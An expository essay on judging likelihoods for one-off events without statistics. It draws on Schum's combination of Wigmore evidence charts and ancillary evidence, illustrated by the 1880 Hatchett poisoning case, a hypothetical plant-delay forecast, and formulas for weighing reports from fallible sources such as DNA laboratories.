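# Judging Likelihoods Without Statistics: Structured Argument and Ancillary Evidence

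## Why likelihoods are needed and why statistics may be missing

Bayes's rule is a theorem of probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence. To apply it to a hypothesis, a person must judge two likelihoods, which are the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. When the same kind of thing happens often, as with blood groups or rainy days, anyone with good records can estimate the likelihoods by counting. But people also want to reason about singular events, which happen once or not at all and so leave no repeated cases to count. They may want to know who shot a payroll guard on a particular afternoon, or whether a particular factory will open on time.

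David Schum proposed a way to judge likelihoods in such cases in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013), which he wrote in 1999 after some 35 years of research on evidence. His method combines structured argument, a written or drawn chain of reasoning that shows every step from the evidence to the hypothesis, with ancillary evidence, which is evidence about the other evidence.

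### Two senses of "likelihood"

In the technical sense, a likelihood is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, written P(evidence | hypothesis), where the bar means "given". In ordinary English, "likelihood" is another word for probability, and people mostly use it of hypotheses, as in "the likelihood that the defendant did it" or "the likelihood of rain".

The statistician R. A. Fisher gave "likelihood" its technical sense in 1921. Karl Pearson and his collaborators had mistaken Fisher's method of estimation for an application of Bayes's theorem, and Fisher wanted a separate word for a quantity that can be used to compare hypotheses but is not the probability of any of them. Edwards (1997) recounts this history in *What Did Fisher Mean by "Inverse Probability" in 1912–1922?* and quotes C. A. B. Smith's later verdict that the choice of word was "a little unfortunate", because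 "likelihood" and "probability" are near synonyms in everyday speech. Edwards is inclined to agree and would have preferred a word that suggested "support".

Confusing the two directions leads to errors. Suppose an expert testifies that blood from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and that 5% of people unconnected to the crime would match by coincidence. The 5% is a likelihood, the probability of a match if the defendant is not the source. A juror who concludes that the defendant is 95% likely to be the source has treated it as the probability that the defendant is not the source given a match. This error is called the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) considers a defendant who had a 1% probability of being the source before the blood test. After the match, the probability is about 17%.

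### Bayes's rule in odds form

The simplest way to do such sums is with odds. Odds of 1 to 3 on a hypothesis mean that it is a third as probable as its denial, which makes its probability 25%. In this form Bayes's rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds without the evidence in question, and the posterior odds are the odds with it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a hypothesis H and evidence E*, in symbols:

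P(H | E*) / P(not H | E*) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E* | H) / P(E* | not H)]

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a new plant will miss its announced opening date (hypothesis H). A technician at the site reports that equipment has failed an acceptance test, which it must pass before the owner takes it over. E stands for the failure and E* for the technician's report of it. The asterisk is Schum's notation, and in a longer essay, *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence*, he insists on the difference because having a report of an event does not entail that the event occurred. The analyst has E* and must infer whether E happened.

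Say the analyst's odds on a delay were 1 to 3 before the report, and that the analyst judges the report four times as probable if the plant is going to be late as it would be if the plant were on schedule. Then the posterior odds are 1/3 × 4, or 4 to 3, and the probability of a delay has risen from 25% to 4/7, about 57%. (Odds of O convert to a probability of O/(1 + O). The conversion works here because the plant must either miss its date or not. Where two rival hypotheses leave a third possibility open, the odds between them do not settle the probability of either.)

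Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the technician's report would give a ratio of 4, and so would 0.08 and 0.02. A single likelihood, however high or low, therefore doesn't show how strong the evidence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a child abuse case in which the prosecutor offers evidence that the child rocks back and forth and that only 3% of children who have not been abused do so. If 3% of abused children also rock, the ratio is 1 and the rocking is not evidence of abuse.

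The likelihood ratio also measures inferential force, which is how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. This differs from how probable the hypothesis ends up. Evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.1% to 35% has a likelihood ratio of about 540, which is very strong, even though the hypothesis is still more probably false than true.

The probability of a delay depends heavily on the analyst's ratio of 4. With a ratio of 2 it would be 40%, and with a ratio of 8 it would be 73%. Two analysts with the same prior odds and the same report can therefore disagree about whether a delay is more likely than not, and Bayes's rule can't determine which of them has the better ratio.

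### What counting can and cannot supply

Sometimes statistics can supply the likelihoods. In *State v. Boyd*, a 1983 Minnesota paternity case, an expert testified that one would have to draw about 1,121 unrelated men at random to find another with all the genes needed to have fathered the child. A man who is not the father therefore has about a 1 in 1,121 chance of matching. A true father is practically certain to match, so the likelihood ratio is about 1,121, which raises even a prior probability of 1% to about 92%. The ratio is based on how common certain genes are in a population, and another expert could check it.

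Even the best statistics of this kind cover only part of an argument. A DNA frequency helps judge whether the suspect is the source of a stain, but not how the stain got there or whether a person who was at the scene committed the crime. Those steps have likelihoods too, and usually no one has collected the data needed to determine them.

Every frequency is measured within some group, which philosophers call the reference class, and the choice of group changes the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates this with its author's chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker, and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the proportion who reach 80 presumably differs between these classes. Similarly, the plant can be grouped with all industrial plants, with those by the same contractor, with those using the same process,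 or with those whose acceptance test went badly. Narrowing the class makes its members more like this plant but leaves fewer of them, until only the plant itself remains.

A past record also does not always provide a usable frequency. In the chapter *Probability Assessment* of his book *Understanding Uncertainty*, the statistician Dennis Lindley considered a political party that had won 22% of elections over the past century. He called it "clearly unsound" to conclude that its chance of winning the next one is about 0.22, because people do not usually regard elections as exchangeable, meaning so alike that their order and identity make no difference. He wrote that no sound and tested method existed for such events, and he thought the chapter was perhaps the least satisfactory in his book.

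Singular events pose a worse problem for a strict frequentist, who defines probability as relative frequency. A coin tossed exactly once lands heads either 100% or 0% of the time, whatever its bias. By the same reasoning, an election or an assassination could only have a probability of 0 or 1. Some frequentists reply that the relevant frequency is the one that would emerge if the trial were repeated forever. That may be right, but, as Schum puts it, "We cannot play the world over again n times", so an analyst who needs a number still cannot get one by counting.

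Statistics are usually scarcer for likelihoods than for prior odds. The analyst might well find that a quarter of comparable plants opened late, which gives prior odds of 1 to 3. To get the likelihood ratio the same way, the analyst would need to know how often similar technicians reported similar failed tests at plants that later opened late, and how often they did so at plants that opened on time. Such records are unlikely to exist.

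### Probability as degree of belief

People who use Bayes's rule without frequencies take its probabilities to be subjective, meaning degrees of belief. One traditional way to measure a degree of belief is by betting. For example, a bet might pay 1 if the plant is late and nothing otherwise. If the analyst would be equally willing to buy or sell that bet at a price of 0.25, then the analyst's probability of a delay is 0.25. Degrees of belief can also lie between 0 and 1 for past events. The acceptance test either failed or did not, but a person who was not there can still be 70% sure that it failed.

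The philosopher Mario Bunge has called the study of subjective probability pseudoscience because, in his view, real probabilities are things one measures. Schum replies, in the essay on a science of evidence, that it is up to Bunge to show how to find probabilities when events are one of a kind and there is nothing to count. That is a fair challenge, since lawyers and historians have to reach conclusions about such events anyway. But it establishes only that judgement is needed, and a critic can accept this and still doubt that one person's number is any better than another's.

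Coherence is the first check on such numbers. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability, such as the law that the probabilities of "late" and "not late" add up to 1. Suppose a bet on each outcome returns 1 if it wins. Someone who pays 0.25 for the bet on "late" and 0.85 for the bet on "not late" spends 1.10 to win 1, and so loses 0.10 whatever happens. But a person can be coherent and still believe nearly anything, including that the technician's report has a likelihood ratio of 400.

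Calibration measures how well probability judgements match what happens. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, explain that a weather forecaster is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 0.7, and likewise for every other probability. They compare coherence to the reliability of a measuring instrument and calibration to its validity. A metre rule that is really 99 cm long, for example, gives consistent but wrong readings. Coherence is necessary for systematically good calibration but does not guarantee it. Calibration can be assessed over a mixture of different events, such as elections, strikes and factory openings, but only if their outcomes are known. Wright and colleagues conclude that an analyst can ensure only coherence where no external standard exists. Likelihoods for singular events are especially hard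 to check, because one of the two is always conditional on something that did not happen. If the plant opens late, nobody will observe whether the technician would have made the same report about a plant that was on schedule.

Conditional independence matters when there is more than one piece of evidence. Two pieces are conditionally independent given a hypothesis if, assuming the hypothesis is true, learning the first does not change the probability of the second. When this holds under both H and its denial, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose the site manager also reports the failed test, and this report alone would also have a ratio of 4. If the two reports are conditionally independent, the combined ratio is 16 and the probability of a delay is 84%. If the manager is only repeating what the technician said, the probability stays at 57%.

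When Janet and Malcolm Collins were tried for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles, the prosecutor asked a mathematician to assume rates for six features of the robbers, including a man with a beard (1 in 10), a man with a moustache (1 in 4) and an interracial couple in a car (1 in 1,000). The rates multiplied to 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968. Multiplying the rates was wrong because men with beards often have moustaches too. The prosecutor had also simply proposed the individual rates, without a reliable method for estimating them.

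When frequencies are missing, likelihoods need some other support. The law has many rules about which evidence a court may hear, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, judges and juries must rely on principles from outside the law to resolve the factual dispute itself. Schum starts from the scholarship that grew up around that gap, above all the work of the American jurist John Henry Wigmore, who from 1913 drew charts of the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. Setting out every link of an argument shows which likelihoods someone has to judge. Ancillary evidence, such as whether the technician was in the room when the test ran, provides the grounds for judging them. Schum found the same idea in decision analysis, the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty. There, *Knowledge Maps* (Howard, 1989) had given the name "evocative information"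 to material that helps a person think about a probability but has no probability of its own in the model.

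## Setting out the argument from evidence to hypothesis

Lawyers of Wigmore's day knew him for his huge treatise on the rules about which evidence a court may hear. Goodwin explains in *Wigmore's Chart Method* (2000) that Wigmore came to want an equally systematic account of how to reason from that evidence. He published one in 1913, first in an article, "The Problem of Proof," and then in a textbook. He wrote it for lawyers preparing a case and for the judges and jurors deciding it.

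Evidence reaches a juror piece by piece, sometimes over weeks. Hay (2008), in *The Demoiselles d'Evanston*, quotes Wigmore's worry that the juror will go wrong by "attending only to some fragments of the mass of data". A chart puts all the evidence on one sheet. Wigmore meant it to "show only what our belief actually is, and how we have reached it", and did not think it could prove the belief correct.

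### The steps of the method

As Schum describes it, the method begins with a list of propositions and ends with a drawing of how they connect.

1. State the ultimate proposition, which is the claim that someone has to prove. Wigmore called it the ultimate probandum, Latin for "thing to be proved".
2. Split it into penultimate propositions, which together establish the ultimate one. For first-degree murder these are that someone killed the victim, that the defendant did it, that the defendant intended it, and that the defendant formed the intention beforehand.
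3. Write a numbered "key list" of every proposition in the argument, including each item of evidence and each intermediate conclusion.
4. For each step, write the generalisation that licenses it. A generalisation is a rule of thumb about the world, such as "people usually report what they saw". (Wigmore himself had doubts about this step.)
5. Draw the chart, with the evidence at the bottom and arrows running upward to the penultimate propositions.
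6. Look for gaps, where one proposition does not really follow from the one below it, and for evidence that has no place on the chart.

### The Hatchett poisoning

On a December night in 1880, Moses Young, a 65-year-old man in Brunswick County, Virginia, died about three hours after drinking whiskey that a near-stranger, Oliver Hatchett, had brought to his house. A jury convicted Hatchett of murder, and the trial court sentenced him to hang. He appealed to the Supreme Court of Virginia. Wigmore later used the case for one of the two full charts in his 1913 article.

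The ultimate proposition was that Hatchett had murdered Young with strychnine. Judge Lewis wrote in *Hatchett v. Commonwealth* that the prosecution had to establish three "essential propositions": that Young died of poison, that Hatchett gave it to him, and that Hatchett did so knowingly and with criminal intent. These were the penultimate propositions.

Schum reproduces the part of Wigmore's chart that deals with whether Young died of poison. A short key list for that question, taken from the facts in Lewis's opinion and with simpler numbering than Wigmore's, could run like this:

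1. Young died of strychnine poisoning.
2. Before he died, his limbs jerked and cramped and his teeth clenched.
3. His wife and two neighbours testified to these symptoms.
4. He may have died of something else, because he suffered from colic and a cart had recently hurt his side.
5. Two physicians testified that, judging by the description, they supposed strychnine had killed him.
6. The witnesses may have described the symptoms wrongly.

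On the chart, an arrow runs up from 3 to 2 and another from 2 to 1. Wigmore used squares for testimony, circles for most other facts, and triangles for objections and replies. Objections go to the left of the proposition they weaken and replies go to the right. Colic and the cart injury (4) go to the left of 1, and the physicians' opinion (5) can go to the right as a reply. The possibility of a bad description (6) goes to the left of 2 and has no reply.

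The chart makes the gaps in the prosecution's case easy to find. Nobody carried out a post-mortem or analysed what was left in the bottle, although Hatchett had returned it a third full and someone later found it. The physicians' opinion therefore depended entirely on what three people said they had seen. The main evidence on whether Hatchett knew about any poison was his remark to a guard that his father had said the drink would "fix" Young. When he testified under oath the next day, he left this out and said only that part of his earlier statement was true. The prosecution showed no motive for either Hatchett or his father.

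About three weeks before the death, the lover of Young's wife had given her something he called strychnine and told her to put it in her husband's food or coffee. This makes it more probable that Young died of strychnine, but less probable that the strychnine came from Hatchett. It also gives the wife, one of the three witnesses to the symptoms, a reason to lie. A person with only an overall impression of the case might count this evidence once, as a vague point in Hatchett's favour. Lewis wrote that the facts raised "grave suspicions" against Hatchett but did not rule out that the wife had killed her husband. The court reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial.

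### Generalisations, objections and Toulmin's scheme

Goodwin shows that Wigmore thought a chart should hardly ever include generalisations, although Schum presents writing them down as part of Wigmore's method, as do most people who teach it now. Wigmore argued that lawyers in court simply offer a fact and draw a conclusion from it, so adding a generalisation to the chart would misdescribe their argument. He also argued that writing it down would settle nothing, because the court would need another inference of the same kind to decide whether to accept it. He made an exception for generalisations supported by something beyond common experience, such as an expert's testimony. He did not follow his own advice strictly, since one of his sample charts includes the proposition that a dismissed employee is likely to be biased against the employer.

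Wigmore preferred to test a step by listing objections and replies. Goodwin illustrates this with an example adapted from the Roman teacher Quintilian, in which a man has blood on his cloak and an accuser infers that he was involved in a stabbing. The generalisation would be that people with bloody cloaks have probably been involved in stabbings. As far as anyone can tell, that is false, yet the blood still seems to be some evidence against him. Asking how else the blood could have got there is more useful. He might have sacrificed a chicken, but a neighbour testifies that he is an atheist who never sacrifices. He might have had a nosebleed, but a doctor has examined his nose and found nothing wrong. The inference gets stronger with each innocent explanation the accuser rules out.

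The example shows that a bad generalisation can make a reasonable inference look silly, not that generalisations are useless. Goodwin thinks Wigmore overstated his case, because people in court do assert and defend common-sense rules. Unwritten rules can also hide prejudice. The trial record described the three witnesses to Young's symptoms as "ignorant negroes", and Lewis gave their ignorance as one reason to doubt the cause of death. His argument depends on the rule that uneducated people describe a dying man's convulsions badly, which he neither stated nor defended. Wigmore had prejudices of his own. Hay points out that Wigmore's textbook reproduced a long passage by the criminologist Hans Gross on the supposed dishonesty of women. Anyone who judges testimony by such a belief should at least have to write it down so that others can object to it.

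In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out a scheme for arguments that gives generalisations a fixed place. Data support a claim, and a warrant justifies the step from the data to the claim. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier states how firmly the claim follows, and a rebuttal states the conditions under which it would fail. In the Hatchett case, the data are the jerking limbs and clenched teeth, and the claim is that strychnine killed Young. The warrant is that such symptoms usually indicate strychnine, and its backing is medical experience. The physicians' "suppose" is the qualifier, and the rebuttal is "unless the witnesses described the symptoms wrongly".

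According to Schum, Toulmin repeated many of Wigmore's ideas without knowing his work. Toulmin's scheme describes a single step in more detail than Wigmore's does, and decision analysts later turned its parts into questions for eliciting people's probabilities. Wigmore's charts are better suited to a large body of evidence and can also show replies to objections, which Goodwin notes Toulmin's diagram cannot.

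Generalisations and objections work well together for someone who needs a probability. The word "usually" in a generalisation means that there are exceptions, and the objections describe what they might be.

### Charting the plant example

The same method works for the plant that may miss its opening date. With the hypothesis at the top and the technician's report at the bottom, the chart looks like this:

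```
H    The plant will miss its opening date
↑
R    Repairs and a new test will use up the spare time in the schedule
↑
E    The equipment failed its acceptance test
↑
B    The technician believes that it failed
↑
E*   The technician reports that it failed
```

Schum calls this cascaded inference, meaning reasoning with at least one uncertain step between the evidence and the hypothesis. Each arrow depends on its own generalisation and can fail for its own reasons.

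| Step | Generalisation | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| E* to B | People on a site usually report test results as they understand them | The technician has a grievance against the contractor |
| B to E | Technicians usually know whether a test passed | The technician mistook an informal trial run for the acceptance test |
| E to R | Equipment that fails usually takes weeks to put right | The fault was a loose sensor |
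| R to H | Plants rarely open before essential equipment has passed | The owner opens one production line on the day and counts that as the opening |

The last objection is about a problem with the hypothesis itself. If the analyst has not decided what counts as opening, evidence about the equipment cannot establish whether the plant is late.

Before drawing the chart, the analyst reached the likelihood ratio of 4 in a single judgment. With the chart, the analyst answers narrower questions, such as how likely the technician would be to believe the test had failed if it had passed, or how likely repairs are to take longer than the schedule allows if the equipment did fail. Each of the four steps needs two probabilities, one for when the proposition it depends on is true and one for when it is false, so the analyst now needs eight numbers instead of two. Some of them are easy to judge, since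 equipment that passed its test won't need repairs for a failure.

Eight judgements are more work than two, and an analyst can get any of them wrong, but each is about something definite enough to investigate. Two analysts who assign ratios of 2 and 8 to the report have little to discuss if they have only those numbers. With the chart, they may find that they agree about the technician but disagree about the repairs, because one expects them to take days and the other months. They can then ask the supplier how long a replacement part takes to arrive.

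The chart also helps the analyst notice a missing step. Someone who reasons straight from "the test failed" to "the plant will be late" assumes there isn't enough time for repairs. This may be true, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### Bayesian networks and the direction of the arrows

A Bayesian network is a diagram of propositions joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each proposition. The table gives the probability that the proposition is true for each combination of true and false among the propositions with arrows pointing to it. Software can calculate how a new piece of evidence changes all the other probabilities. The arrows must not form a loop. As Schum observes, Wigmore's charts also meet this condition, although Wigmore knew nothing of the modern theory.

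Wigmore's arrows run from evidence to hypothesis because that is the direction of the reasoning. In a Bayesian network they usually run from hypothesis to evidence, and Schum writes that colleagues often "chided" him for drawing his the "wrong" way round. To see what depends on the choice, take a shorter version of the plant argument with only the delay (H), the failed test (E) and the report (E*). There are three ways to draw the chain, and each gives a different formula for the probability that all three propositions are true:

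- H → E → E*: P(H) × P(E | H) × P(E* | E)
- H ← E → E*: P(E) × P(H | E) × P(E* | E)
- E* → E → H: P(E*) × P(E | E*) × P(H | E)

All three formulas give the same answer if the numbers are coherent. They also share the assumption that once the analyst knows whether the test failed, the technician's report provides no further information about a delay. They differ in which probabilities a person has to supply. The chain that starts from H uses P(E | H), the kind of likelihood that Bayes's rule requires.

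Schum argues that relevance and causation differ, and that Bayes's rule works just as well where there is only relevance. He is replying to some writers on Bayesian networks, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who have described the arrows as paths of causal influence. The arrow from H to E cannot be causal, because a delay next spring does not cause a test to fail now, but P(E | H) is still a valid probability. If anything, the failed test causes the delay.

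Schum is right about this, but his colleagues' complaint has some merit when there are several pieces of evidence. Suppose the site manager also reports the failed test. If the arrows run from the failure to the two reports, the network correctly represents the failure as a reason for the reports to agree. If they run from the two reports to the failure, with no arrow between the reports, the network wrongly represents the reports as independent of each other. Hearing the technician report a failure should make the analyst expect the same from the manager. An extra arrow between the reports would fix this, but the analyst would then have more probabilities to judge. Wigmore's upward arrows are therefore a good record of someone's reasoning, but an analyst should not simply attach numbers to them and treat the result as a Bayesian network.

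### Limits of the method

Wigmore designed his method for trials, where the law supplies the propositions at the top of the chart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the law defining an offence or a civil claim determines which facts are material to the outcome. Schum calls this an "inferential luxury" and knows of no other field that has it. Scientists, historians and intelligence analysts have no equivalent rules specifying which penultimate propositions would prove a hypothesis.

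A prosecutor can check a list of propositions against the legal definition of the crime, but the analyst of the plant has to draw up a list of conditions without such a definition. Perhaps the plant will open on time if the equipment passes its tests, the power supply is ready, the regulator issues the permits and the owner has hired enough staff. If these conditions are independent and each has a 90% probability, the probability of opening on time is about 66%. But the analyst may have forgotten a condition, such as the delivery of raw materials. If that is also independent and 90% probable, the figure falls to about 59%.

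Competent people can also chart the same evidence differently. One analyst might expect the failed test to cause a delay because repairs will take time. Another might treat it as a sign that the contractor does poor work, and so expect trouble elsewhere on the site even if this fault takes a day to fix. Both arguments are reasonable, and a careful analyst might include both, but they lead to different likelihoods. Wigmore accepted that such variation was unavoidable, because building an argument takes imagination. Two analysts can use his method to see where they differ, but it has no procedure for deciding whose chart is better.

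Wigmore did not say how much detail is enough. He wanted charts to include all the evidence, and Goodwin reports that one student's chart was 37 feet long and another had 613 numbered propositions. In her experience of using and teaching the method, it works well when the alternative to "X did it" is "X did not do it". It becomes clumsy when the alternative is a rival story that explains the same facts, such as "Y did it and framed X", because the chart-maker has to repeat that story beside every item of evidence it explains away. The Hatchett case has this difficulty, since the theory that Young's wife poisoned him bears on the symptoms, the source of the strychnine and her testimony.

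Tillers and Schum (1988), in *Charting New Territory in Judicial Proof*, write that the method has "great power and substantial limitations". They think it illuminates how pieces of evidence relate to one another but is less adequate for the complicated ways in which law orders evidence. They also object that it leaves out time, so in their view it works only while the questions at issue and the evidence stay fixed. That is a reasonable approximation at the end of a trial but a poor one for the plant, where new reports may arrive every week and the owner may announce a different opening date.

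For anyone using Bayes's rule, the most serious limitation is that Wigmore could not calculate the strength of a whole argument. Leclerc, Verges and Vial (2022) quote his ambition to "rationally determine the net persuasive effect of a mixed mass of evidence". But he could express the strength of a step only in words or symbols, such as a doubled arrowhead for a strong inference and a question mark for a weak one, and he had no rule for combining the strengths of several steps. If one argument has two strong steps and a weak one, and another has three moderate steps, his method does not determine which gives the hypothesis more support. Schum and Martin (1982) report in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* that he lamented that logicians had worked out rules for simple inferences but none for a whole mass of mixed evidence.

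One response is to do without numbers. Prakken, in *Analysing reasoning about evidence with formal models of argumentation*, recommends logics of defeasible argument, in which new information can defeat an argument. These logics model reasoning as constructing and comparing arguments for and against a conclusion, which suits the contest between two sides in court. But an analyst who knows that one argument defeats another still doesn't know how probable the technician's report would be if the plant were on schedule. To get a likelihood from the chart, the analyst has to assign probabilities to its steps and combine them by the rules of probability.

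## Breaking a likelihood into parts that can be judged

The analyst's ratio of 4 for the technician's report mixes two judgements: how much more probable a failed test (E) is at a plant that will be late than at one that will open on time, and how far to trust the technician's report of it (E*). Once someone has made these judgements separately, the laws of probability determine how to combine them.

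### One report from a fallible source

The technician could report a failure because the equipment failed, or even though it passed. Two probabilities describe the technician's accuracy. The hit rate, h, is the probability that a source reports an event if it happened, P(E* | E). The false-positive rate, f, is the probability that a source reports an event if it did not happen, P(E* | not E). A false positive can be a lie or an honest mistake.

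If the plant is going to be late, the probability of a true report is P(E | H) × h, and the probability of a false one is [1 − P(E | H)] × f. Adding them gives the likelihood of the report:

P(E* | H) = P(E | H) × h + [1 − P(E | H)] × f = P(E | H)(h − f) + f

For a plant that will be on time, P(E | not H) takes the place of P(E | H). Dividing the first likelihood by the second gives the likelihood ratio that Schum uses for a single witness:

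L = [P(E | H)(h − f) + f] / [P(E | not H)(h − f) + f]

Suppose the analyst judges that a failed test has a probability of 0.8 if the plant will be late and 0.1 if it will be on time. With a perfect source, h is 1 and f is 0, so L is 8. The table shows the effect of varying the false-positive rate (f) when the technician catches 90% of failures (h = 0.9). The last column uses the analyst's prior odds of 1 to 3.

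| f | Probability of the report if late | Probability of the report if on time | L | Probability of a delay after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.722 | 0.099 | 7.3 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 4.1 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 1.5 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 25% |

In the last row, h equals f. The technician is equally likely to report a failure whether or not one happened, so the report is not evidence either way. If f were higher than h, a report of failure would be evidence that the equipment had passed.

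Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by f shows that L depends on h and f only through their ratio, h/f. A technician who catches only half of all failures but has a false-positive rate of 1% has a ratio of 50, which gives an L of 6.8. That is better than the 4.1 for a technician who catches 90% of failures but has a false-positive rate of 10%. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning for forensics, uses the inverse ratio, f/h, and calls it a "lie factor".

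Hit and false-positive rates come from signal detection theory, which separates an observer's ability to tell whether something happened from their readiness to say it did. A perceptive technician who readily reports failures might have h = 0.99 and f = 0.11, while a much less perceptive one who is reluctant to report them might have h = 0.09 and f = 0.01. For both, h is nine times f, so a failure report from either technician has an L of 4.1. Schum and Martin point out more generally in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* that testimony from a poor observer who is strongly biased against giving it can be worth as much as testimony from a sharp observer who is biased in favour of giving it.

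Silence from the first technician has a likelihood ratio of 0.23 and lowers the probability of a delay from 25% to 7%, while silence from the second has a ratio of 0.94 and hardly changes it. An analyst therefore needs to know both h and f, not just their ratio, to interpret a missing report.

### When accuracy depends on the hypothesis

The formula assumes that the technician's report depends only on whether the equipment failed, not on whether the plant will be late. In symbols, P(E* | E, H) = P(E* | E, not H) = h, and likewise for f.

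This can easily be false. If the assumption fails, the analyst needs one pair of rates for late plants (h₁ and f₁) and another for punctual ones (h₀ and f₀):

L = [P(E | H)(h₁ − f₁) + f₁] / [P(E | not H)(h₀ − f₀) + f₀]

Suppose contractors who are running late forbid their staff to discuss failed tests. At a late plant, the technician reports only 10% of real failures and never invents one. At a plant that is on time, people talk freely, and the rates are 0.9 and 0.1 as before. The likelihoods of the report are then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if the plant is late and 0.18 if it is on time, so L is 0.44. The report makes a delay less probable because open talk about failures suggests that the project is on time.

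Each step of the argument still favours a delay when taken alone, because the report makes a failure more probable and a failure makes a delay more probable. Schum and Martin call a chain intransitive if each step favours the hypothesis on its own but the evidence at the bottom does not. They show that this cannot happen when each proposition depends only on the one directly above it. Other patterns of dependence allow it, so checking each arrow on a Wigmore chart separately does not guarantee that the whole argument works.

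### Reports of rare events

Now suppose equipment almost never fails its test at a plant that goes on to open on time, so P(E | not H) is 0.001. If the analyst knew for certain that the equipment had failed, the likelihood ratio would be 0.8/0.001, or 800. A report of the failure from a technician with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1 has a ratio of only 7.3.

Among 10,000 punctual plants, ten would have a real failure, and their technicians would report nine of them. At the other 9,990 plants, technicians would report about 999 failures that never happened. Nearly all the reports would be false positives, and making real failures even rarer would not reduce the number of false positives. If P(E | not H) fell to zero, L would rise only to 1 + P(E | H)(h/f − 1), which is 7.4 here. The likelihood ratio of a report can never exceed h/f, which is 9 for this technician, however strong the evidence from the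 event itself would be.

The ratio is exactly h/f when the source reports on the hypothesis itself, because P(E | H) is then 1, P(E | not H) is 0, and the rest of the formula cancels. *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (2024) uses this result for forensic experts who state only that two samples have the same source or different sources. Studies of how often such experts err can supply h and f.

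An event's rarity matters even when the ratio of its two probabilities stays the same. If P(E | H) is 0.08 and P(E | not H) is 0.01, the event's likelihood ratio is still 8, but with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the report's likelihood ratio drops from 4.1 to 1.5. Bayes's rule uses only the report's likelihood ratio, but the analyst needs the event's actual probabilities to calculate it.

*How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* (Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, 2003) applies Schum's method to DNA evidence by distinguishing a true match between two DNA profiles from a laboratory's report of one. The probability that an unrelated person's profile matches by coincidence may be one in a billion. But if the laboratory would wrongly report a match once in 10,000 comparisons of different profiles, the likelihood ratio of its report is about 10,000, not a billion. Commentators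 at the time generally put the rate of such errors between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which would reduce the ratio to between 1,000 and 100.

This matters most when there is little other evidence. If police found the suspect by searching a database and the prior odds were 1 to 1,000, a reported match with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would leave the odds about even. Yet Thompson and colleagues found that many courts refused to admit a DNA match without statistics on coincidental matches, while no court had rejected one for lack of data on false positives. They describe how an Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of rape in 1993 even though eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had mistaken a mixture of the victim's and the rapist's DNA for a single profile that matched his. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in 1997.

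People may neglect false positives because of a mistake that has the same form as the prosecutor's fallacy. Someone who hears that a laboratory has a false-positive rate of 1% may conclude that a reported match is 99% certain to be real. But if the prior odds of a true match were 1 to 1,000, the probability that the match is real would be only about 9%.

The limit on single reports is also a reason to look for several pieces of evidence. *A defense of Columbo* compares one item that would have a likelihood ratio of ten billion if it were certain with ten independent items that would each have a ratio of 10. If all the items were certain, the ten together would be as strong as the single one. But if each is reported by a source whose hit rate is 1,000 times its false-positive rate, and each reported event has a probability of 0.5 if the hypothesis is true, the single item's ratio falls to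 about 500, while the ten weaker ones still multiply to more than eight billion. The errors must be independent as well as the events, so ten reports arranged by one dishonest person would not have this advantage.

### Longer chains of reasoning

The technician's report is four steps away from the delay on the analyst's chart. The formula for L covers these steps with just four numbers, because P(E | H) and P(E | not H) skip over the repairs, while h and f skip over what the technician believes. To include every step, the analyst can apply the same rule repeatedly. If a proposition has probability a when the one above it is true and b when the one above it is false, then:

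P(lower proposition | H) = P(upper proposition | H)(a − b) + b

The next table follows the chart from the top down to the report. The second and third columns contain the eight judgements, and the rule gives the rest.

| Proposition | If the one above is true | If the one above is false | If the plant is late | If it is on time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs and a new test will use up the spare time | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 39 |
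| The equipment failed its test | 1 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.1 |
| The technician believes that it failed | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 5.5 |
| The technician reports that it failed | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 4.0 |

The ratio in each row is the force the proposition would have if the analyst knew it for certain. Knowing that repairs would use up the spare time would be very strong evidence of a delay. Knowing only that the equipment failed would be weaker evidence, because staff can fix some failures quickly. The 0.08 allows for those failures. The last two rows allow for a technician who is mistaken or insincere. Together they give an h of about 0.9 and an f of about 0.1.

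The final ratio of 4.0 matches the analyst's first guess only because these numbers were chosen to illustrate the method. In practice the two could differ widely, and the analyst would then have to decide whether the guess or one of the eight judgements was wrong.

Schum and Martin found that a weak step does as much damage near the hypothesis as near the evidence if each proposition depends only on the one directly above it, although a strong argument on a poor foundation may seem worse than a weak argument on a good one. The chain is never stronger than its weakest step, wherever that step is. For example, a step with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a weaker one with 0.6 and 0.4 give a likelihood ratio of 1.4 in either order.

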